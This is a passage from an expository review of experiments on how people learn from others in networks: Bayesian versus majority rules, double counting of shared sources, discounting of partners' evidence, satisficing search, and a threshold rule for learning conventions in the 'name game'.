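Bayes's rule had fared better in experiments with smaller networks. Choi, Gale and Kariv ran the first of them, with three people and signals that were right two thirds of the time. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026) summarize the earlier experiments in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*. They report that the design combined three networks (everyone sees everyone, a star and a circle) with three levels of information, in which each player had a probability of 1, 2/3 or 1/3 of receiving a signal. A Bayesian model fitted the guesses well once it included random mistakes and players who allowed for each other's mistakes.

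In three-person networks, the two rules rarely predict different choices. Where everyone sees everyone, players using either rule follow the majority from the second round on. The star is more informative because it has the same shape as the line of A, B and C, where a Bayesian at one end learns from the centre's second guess. But that takes only one step of reasoning about one other person, so success there is weak evidence of how people would cope in a network of seven.

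Corazzini and co-authors used networks of four people and a different task. Players received numbers as signals, tried to estimate the average of everyone's first number, and could pass on any number. Chandrasekhar and colleagues report that the players' final estimates reflected double counting, as they would if people kept averaging. This task tests averaging more directly than the majority rule does, because numbers can convey small changes of opinion. But it also encourages averaging, since players asked to estimate an average may well average whatever they see.

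The two rules were more evenly matched in seven-person networks. In *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks*, Grimm and Mengel (2020) used a star, a circle and a kite, with signals that were right with probability 4/7. They fixed the signals so that exactly four of the seven were correct in every game. They also varied whether players knew only their own neighbours, how many neighbours people had in general, or the whole network.

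Players' knowledge of the network affected how often they guessed correctly, which counts against the simple majority rule because people following it don't use such knowledge. Still, the majority rule matched more individual decisions than Bayesian reasoning did. Each predicted the group's final consensus correctly only about 25% to 30% of the time, so a rule can match most individual decisions and still fail to predict the consensus.

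Grimm and Mengel then fitted a wider family of rules and found that people discount neighbours whose information overlaps, though more crudely than a Bayesian would. In their adjusted rule, people give more weight to their own opinion when more of their neighbours are also neighbours of each other. For example, a person would give less weight to three friends who all talk to one another than to three who have never met. This is consistent with people knowing that friends repeat each other but not working out exactly how much.

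Mueller-Frank and Neri tested general properties of people's behaviour in networks of five or seven. Each person had a private signal that was right two thirds of the time, and knew who their own neighbours were but not how the rest of the network was connected. In Mueller-Frank and Neri's model, people treat each neighbour's guess as if it were based only on that neighbour's private signal. Chandrasekhar and colleagues describe the long-run results as consistent with this model. Everyone ended up with the right answer in 70% of games when five people could all see each other, but in 46.5% when five people formed a star.

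With two equally likely bags and equally good signals, treating each guess as a private signal amounts to the majority rule. Mueller-Frank and Neri's later theoretical paper, *A general analysis of boundedly rational learning in social networks* (2021), shows that this approach can find the best answer on every network only in very lopsided problems, where a single vote for one option should outweigh any number of votes for the other. In other problems, it fails for some sets of first guesses whenever the two most distant people are more than four steps apart, and small close-knit groups also cause failures.

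They also prove that simple rules could do much better if people took account of their neighbours' positions and changed their rule over time. In a network of 1,000 people, eleven who all see each other would be enough, since they could store the necessary information in the pattern of their yes-or-no guesses. A designer would have to set up such a scheme, and the proof gives no reason to expect that people would find it themselves.

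### Players who follow neither rule

Bayesian reasoning is harder in larger networks, so the majority rule might be expected to fit better there. Choi, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Canonical Networks*, tested three networks of 40 people each, with signals that were right 70% of the time. Groups were more likely to settle on a wrong consensus in the "Royal Family" network, where a few celebrities have very many links, as Golub and Jackson's work on influence would suggest. The researchers concluded, mostly from the behaviour of whole groups, that the majority rule fits much better than Bayesian reasoning. However, 25% to 30% of players kept to their first signal throughout, which is hard to reconcile with either model.

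Agranov and colleagues studied individual decisions more closely in 410 games on seven networks of 18 people. Signals were again right 70% of the time, players could see all their neighbours' past guesses, and a game normally ended once nobody had changed their guess for three rounds.

Bayesians and majority-followers should act alike in the second round, but many players fit neither model. When everyone could see everyone, players who already agreed with the majority of first guesses stayed with it 98% of the time, while players in the minority switched only 62% of the time. In the other six networks, the minority switched between 35% and 58% of the time. Averaged over both groups, players departed from the majority 13% of the time when everyone could see everyone. This happens to match the error rate in India and Mexico, which Chandrasekhar and colleagues treated as random slips. If those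 errors were also concentrated among players in the minority, their model of two types misses a tendency of many players to keep their first guess.

The villagers' clans offer some support for this suspicion. If three people each slip at random 13% of the time, at least one of them slips in about a third of rounds, so a clan would seldom stick to the wrong colour for a whole game. The villagers' clans did so in 94.6% of the telling cases, which suggests that people surrounded by agreement probably slip much less often than 13% of the time.

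In the third round, the two rules can again lead to different guesses. Agranov and colleagues looked at 462 decisions by players who had followed both rules up to then, and counted how often they changed their guess.

| | Majority rule: keep | Majority rule: change |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian reasoning: keep | 1.8% | 5.1% |
| Bayesian reasoning: change | 32.8% | 42.1% |

These players, all at universities, responded more to the reasons a Bayesian would have for changing than to a local majority. This agrees with the mixed results for the Mexican students and contrasts sharply with the results for the villagers. But even when both rules prescribed a change, most players did not make one.

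A simple preference for one's own opinion doesn't explain the pattern either. If each player gave in only when some fixed number of neighbours disagreed, the smallest opposition that moved a player should exceed the largest that the player resisted. Agranov and colleagues could check this for 398 players, and it held for only 65. Grimm and Mengel's adjusted rule fails as well. Under that rule, the player at the centre of a star should discount nobody and switch whenever outvoted, because the centre's neighbours never see each other. But centres who had started in the minority switched less than half the time.

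Trust seems to be part of the explanation. Players at the edge of a network were 11 points more likely to adopt a better-informed neighbour's differing guess if they had just seen that neighbour change their mind. Under both rules, seeing this change should not affect the player's third guess, but the effect makes sense if players worry that the neighbour is as stubborn as everybody else. Agranov and colleagues calculated how much this worry could justify ignoring a well-placed neighbour, given how stubborn such neighbours really were, and found that players ignored them much more than that.

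The researchers then tested the idea by withholding one player's signal. In one of their networks, nine people all see each other, and one of them, the gatekeeper, also sees nine others who see only the gatekeeper. In six new sessions, the researchers gave the other 17 players the same signals as in the original sessions, gave the gatekeeper none, and told everyone so. Gatekeepers whose first guess was in the minority now switched to the right colour 90% of the time, up from 59%. The share of games in which everyone finished with the right answer rose from 12% to 19%, and the share in which most people finished with the wrong one fell from 12% to 7%. Withholding the signal helped because the gatekeeper had no signal of their own to defend and the others had less reason to doubt the gatekeeper. The new sessions ran online and the originals in physical laboratories, which may explain some of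 the change.

Agranov and colleagues suggest that people may reason much as Bayesians do but dislike changing their answer. If a correct guess is worth 1 and changing a guess subtracts c, a player changes only when the other colour has a probability above (1 + c)/2. If c is 0.4, this threshold is 70%, so a player who thinks the other colour is 60% likely keeps the old guess. Like Simon's satisficer, this player settles for an answer that isn't the best available, but does so to avoid switching rather than because the answer meets a standard. Agranov and colleagues have not fitted the model to their data, and they expect that c would have to vary with the strength of the evidence, and perhaps with how closely other players are watching.

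## Laboratory tests with repeated and second-hand information

When people make mistakes in a network experiment, researchers often can't tell why. A player who ignores a neighbour may distrust the neighbour's reasoning, misunderstand the network or dislike changing an answer. To separate these causes, experimenters can give one person a few reports, explain exactly where each came from, and measure how much weight the person gives them.

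### Four reports with a shared source

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked students in Bonn to estimate how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each produced a number that was right on average but contained a random error. One group saw the four numbers directly, for example 12, 9, 10 and 0. The best estimate from these numbers was their average, 7.75.

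The other group saw A's number and three reports from intermediaries, each of which had averaged A's number with that of B, C or D. In the same example, these students saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could recover the hidden numbers by doubling each of the last three reports and subtracting 12, so they had the same information as the first group and should have given the same estimate. Someone who averages the four numbers they saw gets 9.875. This gives A's number five eighths of the weight instead of a quarter, because it also makes up half of each intermediary's report.

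In this task the median estimate was 8 among students who saw the original numbers and 9.1 among those who saw the averages. The groups differed significantly in nine of ten such tasks, always in the direction that double counting predicts. The students who saw the averages earned about €2.70 less, nearly half of what participants typically earned for accuracy. Distrust can't explain the gap, since the sources were computers of equal quality. Ignorance of the set-up can't explain it either, since students could start only after correctly working out some intermediaries' reports themselves.

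Enke and Zimmermann measured naivety on a scale where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 is the plain average of the four reports. The median student whose reports shared a source scored 0.68. Scores clustered near the two ends of the scale, so many people either corrected for the overlap or ignored it almost completely. Enke and Zimmermann also fitted a model with two types of student, and estimated that 17% belonged to a nearly correct group and 83% to a group with an average score of 0.79. Answers in the larger group were very scattered, so it probably includes people who made other mistakes. The median was only 0.24 in a repeat with 46 students who decided for themselves when to stop reading the instructions and begin, so the size of the error is less certain than the main result suggests.

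### Noticing the problem and solving it

The researchers then changed the task in several ways to find out what caused the error.

| Version of the shared-source task | Median naivety |
|---|---|
| Four computers, three intermediaries | 0.68 |
| The same, with three times the pay for accuracy | 0.65 |
| Two computers, one intermediary | 0.00 |
| Two computers, three intermediaries | 0.25 |
| Original task, mixed with tasks that had no shared source | 0.02 |
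| Original task, with a hint to think about what the intermediaries do | 0.09 |
| Original task, with advice to find the average of the computers' numbers | 0.00 |

The error disappeared when students saw only A's number and the average of A and B. That average was already the right answer, so this version required no calculation and can't show whether arithmetic or something else had caused the error.

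The version with two computers and three intermediaries is more informative. If A's number is 12 and B's is 9, the student sees 12, 10.5, 12 and 11.25, where 11.25 is three parts A to one part B. The right answer is still 10.5, and the student can still copy it. Even so, average naivety was 0.34 higher than with one intermediary. The extra reports made the overlap harder to see, but they didn't make the sums harder.

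Other versions kept the original arithmetic and drew students' attention to the overlap. In the mixed version, the instructions described the two arrangements side by side and told students to check which one applied in each task. That removed nearly all the error, and a version with a hint worked almost as well. Tripling the pay made students spend more time on each task but didn't improve their estimates.

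This pattern fits a failure to notice the problem much better than a limit on computing, because most of these students could do the calculation once they saw it was needed. The theorems on the hardness of Bayesian updating therefore don't explain the error, at least in a problem this small. Enke and Zimmermann did not try to distinguish students who overlooked the shared source from those who saw it but didn't realise they could remove its effect, since the same prompt helps both groups.

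Students could correct distortions within a single report. When the intermediaries multiplied the original numbers by 1.5, almost everyone adjusted for it. In another version, machines added a known constant to each of the averaged reports. Students typically subtracted the constant but still double counted A, which the reports had in common.

People may not learn much about this from experience. In the example above, the container held 10 items, so the naive answer of 9.875 was closer to the truth than the correct method's 7.75. The correct method is more accurate over many tasks, but someone who judges by a few results may not discover that. Enke and Zimmermann also had students trade assets based on such reports and told them the true value after every round. Traders with a shared source showed little or no sign of learning.

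### Choosing one after another

The economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin model a similar mistake among people who choose in sequence. Everyone sees the earlier choices and treats each one as though it reflected only the private signal of the person who made it. Suppose people in a queue each draw a ball from one of the two bags and announce exactly how sure they are. A Bayesian combines their own ball with the last announcement, which already includes everything before it, while a naive person adds up all the announcements.

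If the first two people draw yellow balls and everyone after them draws blue, naive people announce leads for yellow of 1, 2, 2, 4, 8 and 16 balls, and the lead keeps doubling. The tenth person announces a lead of 256 balls for yellow, although the ten people have drawn two yellow balls and eight blue ones.

Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, tested this with 168 students in London. Each student received a signal, the number of heads minus the number of tails in 100 simulated coin flips. They then estimated the sum of their own signal and those of all earlier players, whose estimates they could see. The sum corresponds to a total of balls, so the task has the logic of social learning without any probabilities.

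In one version, students moved one at a time, and the right method was to add one's own signal to the last estimate. From the fourth player on, about three quarters did this, and only 4% followed the naive rule. But a few early errors carried through to later players, so only 17% of these later estimates were correct. Of all incorrect estimates, 72% erred in the direction of double counting. Students still earned £18.25 on average, compared with the £16.99 they would have earned using only their own signals.

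In the other version, four students moved at once in each of six rounds. Every second-round estimate should include all four first-round signals, so a third-round player who adds up the second-round estimates counts those signals four times and must subtract the first-round estimates three times to correct for this. Eyster and Rabin call this anti-imitation, meaning that a player should lower an estimate because somebody's earlier one was high.

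About 35% of third-round players and about 10% of players in later rounds did this correctly. From the third round on, 23% of estimates matched the naive rule exactly and 60% matched none of the rules the researchers tried. Still, 78% of the misses were on the side the naive rule predicts. By the sixth round, each first-round signal counted nearly 20 times on average, which is far too much but far less than the 625 times the naive rule implies. True sums in the last round were mostly between 10 and 70 away from zero, but the average estimate was more than 600 away.

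Students in this version earned £14.93 on average, but would have earned £18.32 by reporting only their own signals. Their earnings would have been highest if they had discounted what they inferred from others by 98%. This is stronger evidence of harm than the network experiments offer, because learning from others left these students worse off than ignoring them would have.

Knowing the right method did not guarantee a good estimate. In one game, a student playing in the sixth round entered −2,046 when the correct answer was −2. The student had added and subtracted the earlier estimates correctly for a game in which everyone else reasoned correctly, but the others had not, and the calculation magnified their mistakes.

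### Why seeing more people can hurt

In *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*, Krishna Dasaratha and Kevin He model naive people on networks where each person sees only some of those who went before. Each person gives every earlier announcement a weight q, which is 1 if everyone sees everyone and smaller if links are weaker or rarer. Each person's signal then has 1 + q times as much influence on later opinion as the next person's. The first few people therefore influence the outcome more in denser networks.

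If signals follow a bell curve, a long queue of naive people ends up about as accurate as one person who pools (2 + q)/q independent signals. That is nine signals if q is 1/4, fewer than four if q is 3/4, and three if q is 1 and everyone sees everyone before them, however long the queue. Adding links would not make Bayesians less accurate. Mixing two separate groups of naive people also lowers accuracy in this model, because groups that rarely see each other keep more of their evidence independent.

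Dasaratha and He tested the prediction with queues of 40 people who guessed between two states. People saw each predecessor's guess with probability 25% in 130 sparse queues and 75% in 130 dense queues. The last eight people in a sparse queue guessed correctly 12.6% more often than people with no one to observe, compared with 5.7% more often in a dense queue. If density made no difference, a gap this large would arise about 2% of the time. Density had no clear effect averaged over all 40 people, because people near the front did better when they saw more. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) states that extra observations help when they are not correlated through common social information.

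The theory assumes people announce exact beliefs, but players in the experiment announced only a guess, so the result supports the direction of the prediction but not its size. The result also doesn't show that everyone was naive. Dasaratha and He point out that a mix of naive people and people who ignore others would produce the same pattern.

### Underusing other people's evidence

In the oldest experiments of this kind, people often ignore others. Participants take turns guessing which of two states is true, each with one private signal and a view of earlier guesses. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 such experiments and estimated how often each guess would have been correct. When following others against one's own signal was the better choice, most people failed to do so. The average player gave up a private signal only when the odds were more than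 2 to 1 that it was wrong, although anything above even odds should have been enough. An earlier version of the paper put earnings in these situations at 53% of what was possible, little better than guessing at random.

These figures probably overstate the problem. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, noticed that Weizsäcker estimated the reliability of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had fixed it and told the players. Such estimates can be far off when there are few observations of each situation. They showed that the method makes even simulated players with correct expectations appear to rely too much on their own signals.

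With the true reliabilities and 30,683 decisions, the bias was smaller but still present. Players switched once their own signal was about 61% likely to be wrong, instead of 68%. They made the better choice 60% of the time, instead of 44%, and earned 87% of what was possible. In the two-bag example, a person with a blue ball should switch when the others' evidence for yellow amounts to more than one ball. The original estimate implies that people wait for about 1.8 balls, and the corrected estimate implies about 1.5. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also cite their own experiment with almost 20,000 observations, in which the bias nearly vanished.

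Even when people in these games are really reluctant to follow others, their reluctance could have several causes, since other players may be careless or confused. *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026) removed this doubt by letting people learn others' signals directly. In Chennai, 500 adults guessed how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red. In some rounds each person drew two sets of balls. In others, a partner drew the second set, and the two could talk before guessing privately. Partners shared their earnings, so neither had a reason to hide anything.

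An extra red ball in a person's own second set raised the guess by 0.52 on average, while one drawn by the partner raised it by only 0.24, or 54% less. Poor communication does not explain the gap, because when the experimenter told people exactly what the partner had drawn, their guesses responded even less, by 0.07.

In a further experiment, participants sat beside their partner and watched the draws, but they still responded 41% less to the partner's balls than to their own. The figure is imprecise because the pandemic ended the experiment with 292 of the planned 800 participants. Distrust is unlikely to explain the result, since participants saw both sets of draws themselves.

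The gap was smaller in an online experiment with 4,489 people in Britain and the United States, who responded 17% less to a partner's draws than to their own. Among those who clicked a button to make their own draws and watched identical animations of the partner's draws, the gap was 19%. When nobody had to click and only a label showed whose ball it was, the gap fell to 4% and was not distinguishable from zero, though some gap remained in a more detailed statistical model. People therefore seem to give evidence more weight when they have done something to obtain it.

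As with correlation neglect, people seem mostly unaware of the bias, and higher pay doesn't remove it. Among the online participants, the 77% who said they had treated both sets of draws alike still gave the partner's draws 15% less weight. Forgetting is at most part of the cause, because people who remembered both sets perfectly gave the partner's draws 9% less weight.

### Whether one rule can produce both errors

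People therefore count some evidence from others too often and other evidence too little. Averaging with a heavy weight on one's own information can cause both errors at once. Suppose one of the Bonn students also had a private measurement as good as each computer's, gave it half the weight, and divided the rest equally among the four reports from the shared-source version. Each of the five measurements should get 20% of the weight, but A's would get 31% and the other three computers' would get 6% each. The student would double count A's measurement while giving the four computers' measurements too little weight overall, 50% instead of 80%.

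Averaging can't explain the London experiment with four players per round, where estimates went far beyond any signal. Players had to estimate a sum, which encouraged them to add. Adding reports at a discount explains this case too. Under this rule, people count their own ball fully and each report they hear as, say, 0.46 of a ball, the figure from the conversations in Chennai. One new report then counts for too little. A ball repeated by three people counts as 1.38 balls, which is too much.

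This rule predicts that people will be too stubborn when one or two others disagree with them and too easily swayed by a large crowd whose members copied each other. Eyster and colleagues describe an experiment by March and Ziegelmeyer that gives some support for this. People with very precise private signals tended to do worse when a large enough crowd of less informed people contradicted them.

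No fixed discount fits all the experiments. Most of the London students who moved one at a time gave the last estimate its full weight. Conlon and colleagues' participants discounted a partner's draws by between 4% and 87%, depending on the setting. The failure to subtract repeated evidence also varies, as the hints in Bonn show. If a modeller can choose a new discount for each setting, the rule can describe both errors but can't predict when either will occur.

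The two errors may also come from different people. A group in which some members count every report as new and others ignore reports would show both errors on average. The Bonn students had no private evidence to favour, and the pairs in Chennai had no shared source to double count, so neither experiment can show whether the same person makes both errors. The London students had private signals and overlapping reports, but by the later rounds their estimates varied too much to show what weight they gave their own signals. A direct test would give each person a private signal and a set of reports, and vary how many repeat the same source.

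## Laboratory tests of stopping at good enough

Participants in the experiments on averaging and double counting received every report automatically, so they could not stop looking once satisfied. Testing satisficing requires people to search for themselves. In the most direct test of this kind, students looked for the largest prize in a list, without learning from others.

### Recording a search

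In *Search and Satisficing* (2011), Caplin, Dean and Martin gave New York University students lists of 10, 20 or 40 prizes. Each prize was a dollar amount, written in words as a string of three or seven additions and subtractions. The average prize was about $4 and none was more than $35, and the students knew the distribution of amounts. In an ordinary version with no time limit, students missed the best prize in 38% of rounds and won 17% less than they could have.

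To find out why students missed the best prize, the researchers ran another version that recorded provisional choices. Students could select a prize and change their selection at any time. At the end of the round, the computer revealed a random moment within the two minutes allowed, and only the prize selected at that moment counted. Students therefore had a reason to switch whenever they found a better prize, and their clicks recorded the search.

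Suppose a student selects a $7 prize, switches to an $11 prize and then submits, although the list also contains a $14 prize. The student kept searching at $7 and stopped at $11, so their aspiration level probably lies between the two. Caplin and colleagues combined many such decisions to estimate one aspiration level for each version of the task, allowing for random variation between decisions.

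| Prizes in the list | Aspiration level, three operations | Aspiration level, seven operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

Students set lower standards when the sums were harder and higher ones when the list was longer. They continued below the estimated standard and stopped above it in about 86% of decisions with short sums and 78% with long ones, compared with 50% for someone who stops at random. The researchers calculated these rates from the same searches they used to estimate the standards, so the rates measure fit, not how well the standards would predict new searches.

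Two other explanations fit the data worse. If students had searched for a fixed time, they would all have stopped at about the same moment, but those who found a large prize first stopped quickly and those who switched most often took much longer. If they had checked every prize and made mistakes in the arithmetic, they would often have switched to a smaller prize, but 68 of the 76 students switched to larger prizes far more consistently than chance would produce. A model of such mistakes also predicted that students would miss the best of 40 difficult prizes 44% of the time, but they missed it 81% of the time.

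### Whether the standard was optimal

Optimal search also ends at a threshold, so how the threshold changes is more informative than its existence. An optimal searcher's threshold would not depend on the length of the list, but the students' thresholds did.

In the ordinary version, the estimated levels for short sums were $10.05 in a list of 10 prizes, $11.73 in a list of 20 and $16.38 in a list of 40. For somebody who cares only about money, these levels are optimal if checking a prize costs about 32, 21 and 6 cents respectively, but the sums were equally hard in all three lists. Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students may have brought a habit from everyday life, where people don't know what is on offer and a longer list is worth exploring further.

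Some of the rise may come from how the researchers identified stopping. A student who checked all ten prizes but miscalculated the best one looks like a student who stopped early. The best prize is worth about $12 on average in a list of 10 and $17 in a list of 40, so such mistakes would also make the estimated level rise with list length.

Because the payment moment was random, a switch late in the round was less likely to count, so an optimal searcher would lower the standard as the seconds passed. Caplin and colleagues found no sign that students did this. Of the comparisons that could contradict a fixed standard, 24% did, compared with 32% for a falling standard. The researchers concluded that students may have followed a rule of thumb that does reasonably well in many situations, which was Simon's original idea.

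The eye-tracking evidence is less clear. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's gaze as they chose among different numbers of options under time pressure. People were good at picking the best option they had looked at, but their rule for stopping had features of both optimal search and satisficing.

### Estimating the standard from choices

Researchers usually have only people's final choices. Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus (2022), in *A simple satisficing model*, offer a way to estimate a standard from such data, if the order in which people looked at the options is known. In their model, a person considers the options one at a time and takes the first that passes. The chance that an option passes is

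1 ÷ (1 + e^(standard − value))

Suppose the standard is 2 and the options are worth 1, 2 and 3, with a 27%, 50% and 73% chance of passing. A person who meets them in that order chooses the first option in 27% of cases, the second in 37% and the third in 27%. In the remaining cases, roughly 10%, nothing passes and the person falls back on another rule, such as taking the first or last option. If the order is reversed, the person chooses the option worth 3 in 73% of cases. In the usual model, where people choose the best option but make random errors in valuing the options, the option worth 3 is chosen 67% of the time in either order.

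The estimate therefore depends heavily on the order in which people read the options. In earlier work, Sandorf and Campbell had only an ordinary survey, so they assumed that people read from left to right. They tested 944 satisficing rules and found that only a minority of respondents followed any of them. The students at New York University satisficed much more often, perhaps because each prize took effort to evaluate.

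Sandorf and colleagues tested the new model on simulated choices and on a survey designed to compare the usual display with one in which people uncover options one by one. They hold the standard for a good enough option constant to keep the model simple. Simon's satisficer lowers it after a run of bad options, so a good fit would support only the part of his theory that doesn't involve adjusting the standard.

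### The name game

In their 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, *A Simple Threshold Captures the Social Learning of Conventions*, Douglas Guilbeault, Spencer Caplan and Charles Yang applied the idea of a good-enough standard to how people learn conventions from each other, such as whether to greet colleagues with a handshake. Much of their evidence comes from earlier "name game" experiments.

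Players in a network see a photograph of a stranger's face. In every round, a computer pairs them at random, and each independently types a name for the face. No name is correct in itself, but partners earn money if the names they type match and lose money if they don't. In the version that Centola and colleagues (2018) describe in *Tipping Point Supplementary Materials*, players gained or lost 10 cents and then saw what their partner had typed. In groups of 24, 48 and 96 people, 264 in all, many names circulated at first, but after 20 to 30 rounds nearly everyone in a group used the same one.

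The researchers reconstructed what each player had seen and compared four rules for choosing the next name:

- Imitation repeats the most recent name that succeeded.
- Optimisation always picks the most common name in memory.
- Proportional sampling picks each name as often as it occurs in memory.
- The threshold rule samples in proportion until one name fills enough of memory, then always picks that name.

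Suppose a player remembers the last 12 names, and six are "Emma", four are "Anna" and two are "Ruth". A player who optimises always picks "Emma", while one who samples proportionally picks it half the time. A player using the threshold rule also picks it half the time, because six is below the threshold of eight for 12 memories. Once "Emma" fills eight of the 12 places, that player always picks it, despite the four exceptions.

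### The Tolerance Principle

The number eight comes from the Tolerance Principle, which Yang first proposed to explain how children learn grammar. English-speaking children learn that verbs add "-ed" in the past tense, although "go" becomes "went" and "run" becomes "ran". According to the principle, a rule that could apply to N words survives if the number of exceptions is at most

N ÷ ln N

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 12 words the limit is 4.8, so a rule can have four exceptions. For 100 words it can have 21, and for 1,000 it can have 144. The tolerable share of exceptions falls from a third to about a seventh as the vocabulary grows.

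Yang derived the formula from the time it takes to find a word. Before applying a rule, a child has to check a mental list of exceptions, and if the list is too long, it is quicker to memorise every word separately. The logarithm comes from an assumption about how often people use common and rare words. In grammar, N counts different words, but in the name game it counts remembered encounters, many of them with the same name. Yang's argument about word lists therefore doesn't explain why the formula should hold for names, so support for it there has to come from the data.

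Even for grammar, the data are mixed. Pankratz, Culbertson and Kirby (2025), in *Linguistic Rule Generalisation Creates the Same Distributional Structure That Feeds It*, taught adults an invented language with two plural endings. One group learned eight nouns that took one ending and four that took the other, the same numbers as in the name game. Under the Tolerance Principle, learners should treat the eight-noun ending as the rule and use it for new nouns.

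Many participants used each ending about half the time. Across this group and another with a different mix of nouns, people chose the ending the researchers expected them to prefer only about 53% of the time, or 56% if they had memorised all the nouns. Pankratz and colleagues found that a preference for endings seen with rare nouns explained the results better. These results don't directly refute the convention result, because participants saw both endings equally often, so anyone who counted encounters instead of nouns had no reason to prefer either. Adults may also learn grammar differently from children.

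### How the threshold rule fared

According to *How People Learn Social Norms*, a summary of the study, the threshold rule predicted 87.9% of players' choices once their 12-place memories were full, compared with 81.1% for imitation and 75.2% for optimisation. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, gives about the same figures for the threshold rule and imitation but only about 60% for optimisation. The difference may depend on which rounds each figure includes, because optimisation predicted about 31% of choices before a convention formed.

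The threshold rule's large advantage over optimisation is puzzling. When a name has passed the threshold, both rules predict that name. When none has, optimisation predicts the leading name, while the threshold rule draws a name at random, with weights. If people choose the leading name more often than any other, a random draw cannot predict single choices better than always naming the leader. The advantage must then come partly from something else, such as differences in each model's memory or how the researchers scored predictions that involve chance.

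When the most common name filled 48% of a player's memory, players chose it about 61% of the time. An optimiser would have chosen it every time, so this is good evidence against strict optimisation. But players also chose it more often than the threshold rule predicts, since the rule uses proportional sampling at this stage and so predicts 48%. A preference that strengthens gradually as a name becomes more common might fit as well as a sudden switch.

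Guilbeault and colleagues also compared the rule with several other forms of optimisation, including Bayesian inference, and it still did best. They repeated the analysis for a range of memory lengths. This matters because the formula, which they call parameter-free, has no adjustable constant but still requires a modeller to decide how many encounters people remember. If people remember six encounters, a name needs to appear in only three of them, so two names could pass at once, but if they remember 24, it needs to appear in 17.

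A good fit at 12 memories cannot establish the formula either, since a plain two-thirds majority also requires eight. At 24 memories the formula requires 17 and a two-thirds majority 16, and the two rules become easy to tell apart only with much longer memories, such as 100, where they require 79 and 67. Guilbeault and colleagues wrote in a 2025 preprint that they "precisely identify" the threshold, but in the published paper they wrote "effectively estimate", a weaker wording that the evidence supports better.

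Setting the threshold by a formula is still better than choosing it after seeing the results, because a threshold chosen afterward lets aspiration models explain almost anything. Caplan has put the code online in the *name-game* repository, so other researchers can try different thresholds on the same data. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the convention result or a direct challenge to it.

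### Overturning a convention

Centola and colleagues also tested the rule in ten trials in which a group settled on a name and planted players then insisted on another. The planted players, whom the real participants could not identify, made up less than 25% of the group in five trials and more in the other five. The old name survived when the minority was small, but the new name could take over once the minority reached about 25%.

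The threshold rule may explain why a modest increase in the minority can matter so much. Suppose each player remembers 12 encounters and stops treating the old name as a fixed rule if five or more of them were with dissenters. If everyone else still uses the old name, about 0.4% of players will have reached this threshold at any time when dissenters are 10% of the group, and about 16% when dissenters are 25%. Those players begin to use the new name some of the time, which gives everyone else more exceptions to remember.

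In simulations, the threshold rule came closer than the other rules to the human groups' tipping points. Imitation did badly because it implied that dissenters making up 10% of a group could overturn a convention. The threshold rule's closer match is useful support for it because Guilbeault and colleagues did not fit the formula to these trials. But the experiments had only a few groups on each side of 25% dissenters, so they cannot locate the human tipping point exactly.

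### What counts as good enough

Supporters of the Tolerance Principle say it supplies the missing part of Simon's theory. *Social satisficing* (2024), a conference abstract on the same work, argues that satisficing had been of limited use because nobody had specified what counts as good enough. This criticism is fair, since Simon gave no formula for the first aspiration level.

A name-game player, however, judges how consistently others behave, whereas Simon's house seller judges an offer by its price. After committing to a name, the player stops trying alternatives but keeps receiving information, and enough dissenters can undo the commitment. This resembles satisficing in the broad sense, but it does not show that people stop gathering evidence when they are sure enough.

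A convention is also right because others follow it, so the most common name in a player's memory is evidence of what will succeed, and exceptions disappear as the group converges. When people are learning a fact, the exceptions may never disappear. On average, two in seven balls from the yellow bag are blue, however many a person draws, but the Tolerance Principle allows a smaller share of exceptions as N grows. Beyond about 33 balls, a person who remembered them all and followed the principle would typically find too many blue ones and go back to guessing, even though Bayes's rule would by then put the odds for the yellow bag at several hundred thousand to one.

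A short memory avoids this problem, but it also prevents any lasting gain from further evidence. Someone who remembers only the last 12 balls would be committed to the yellow bag about 76% of the time and undecided for most of the rest.

The researchers' second experiment, which was preregistered, tests something closer to learning a fact. In the "mind-reading game" described in Levitt's *The Mysterious Process of Human Learning That Machines Can't Copy* (2026), players used somewhat noisy behaviour to predict whether another person would choose red or blue. OKDIARIO's *Psychology suggests that people do not adopt an office habit* (2026) reports that 782 of 800 recruits finished the task and passed an attention check. The threshold rule matched people's learning speed more closely than any of its rivals did.

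A player's guess does not change the partner's preferred colour, so this is some evidence that the threshold extends beyond conventions. But the signals all concerned one partner's behaviour, and players did not have to judge whether several people were repeating the same source. In the earlier example where everyone repeats the colour that H drew, all 12 remembered reports would agree and easily pass the threshold, although H is wrong 29% of the time.

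## Evidence from villages and everyday networks

Outside the laboratory, people choose whom to talk to, rarely know whom their contacts talk to, and often have nothing to say about the topic being studied. Researchers have to work out what information reached a person before they can study how that person combined it.

### A treasure hunt on a campus

Mobius, Phan and Szeidl (2015, *Treasure Hunt*) ran an experiment in May 2006 with 789 third- and fourth-year students at a private American university. The students answered three questions about an imaginary treasure, such as whether Julius Caesar or Napoleon had found it. For each question, every student received a suggested answer that had a 57.5% chance of being right. The researchers told them that most participants had the right suggestion and encouraged them to talk to each other. For four days, students could log in, change their answers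 and name the people they had talked to. Students won two cinema tickets if all three of their final answers were right.

The suggestions were right in 55.0% of cases and the final answers in 61.3%. Anyone who pooled all 789 suggestions would almost certainly have got every answer right, so most of the information never reached most people. The 370 students with at least one recorded conversation improved more than the rest, from 56.7% to 67.0%. On average, they had 26 people within two steps in the network of conversations, and someone who knew all 26 people's suggestions would have been right about 75% of the time.

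Because the suggestions were random, Mobius and colleagues could estimate how much one student's suggestion influenced another's answer. A conversation partner's suggestion had about 40% as much weight as the student's own, and a suggestion from a partner's partner had 11%. Suggestions from students further away had no detectable effect.

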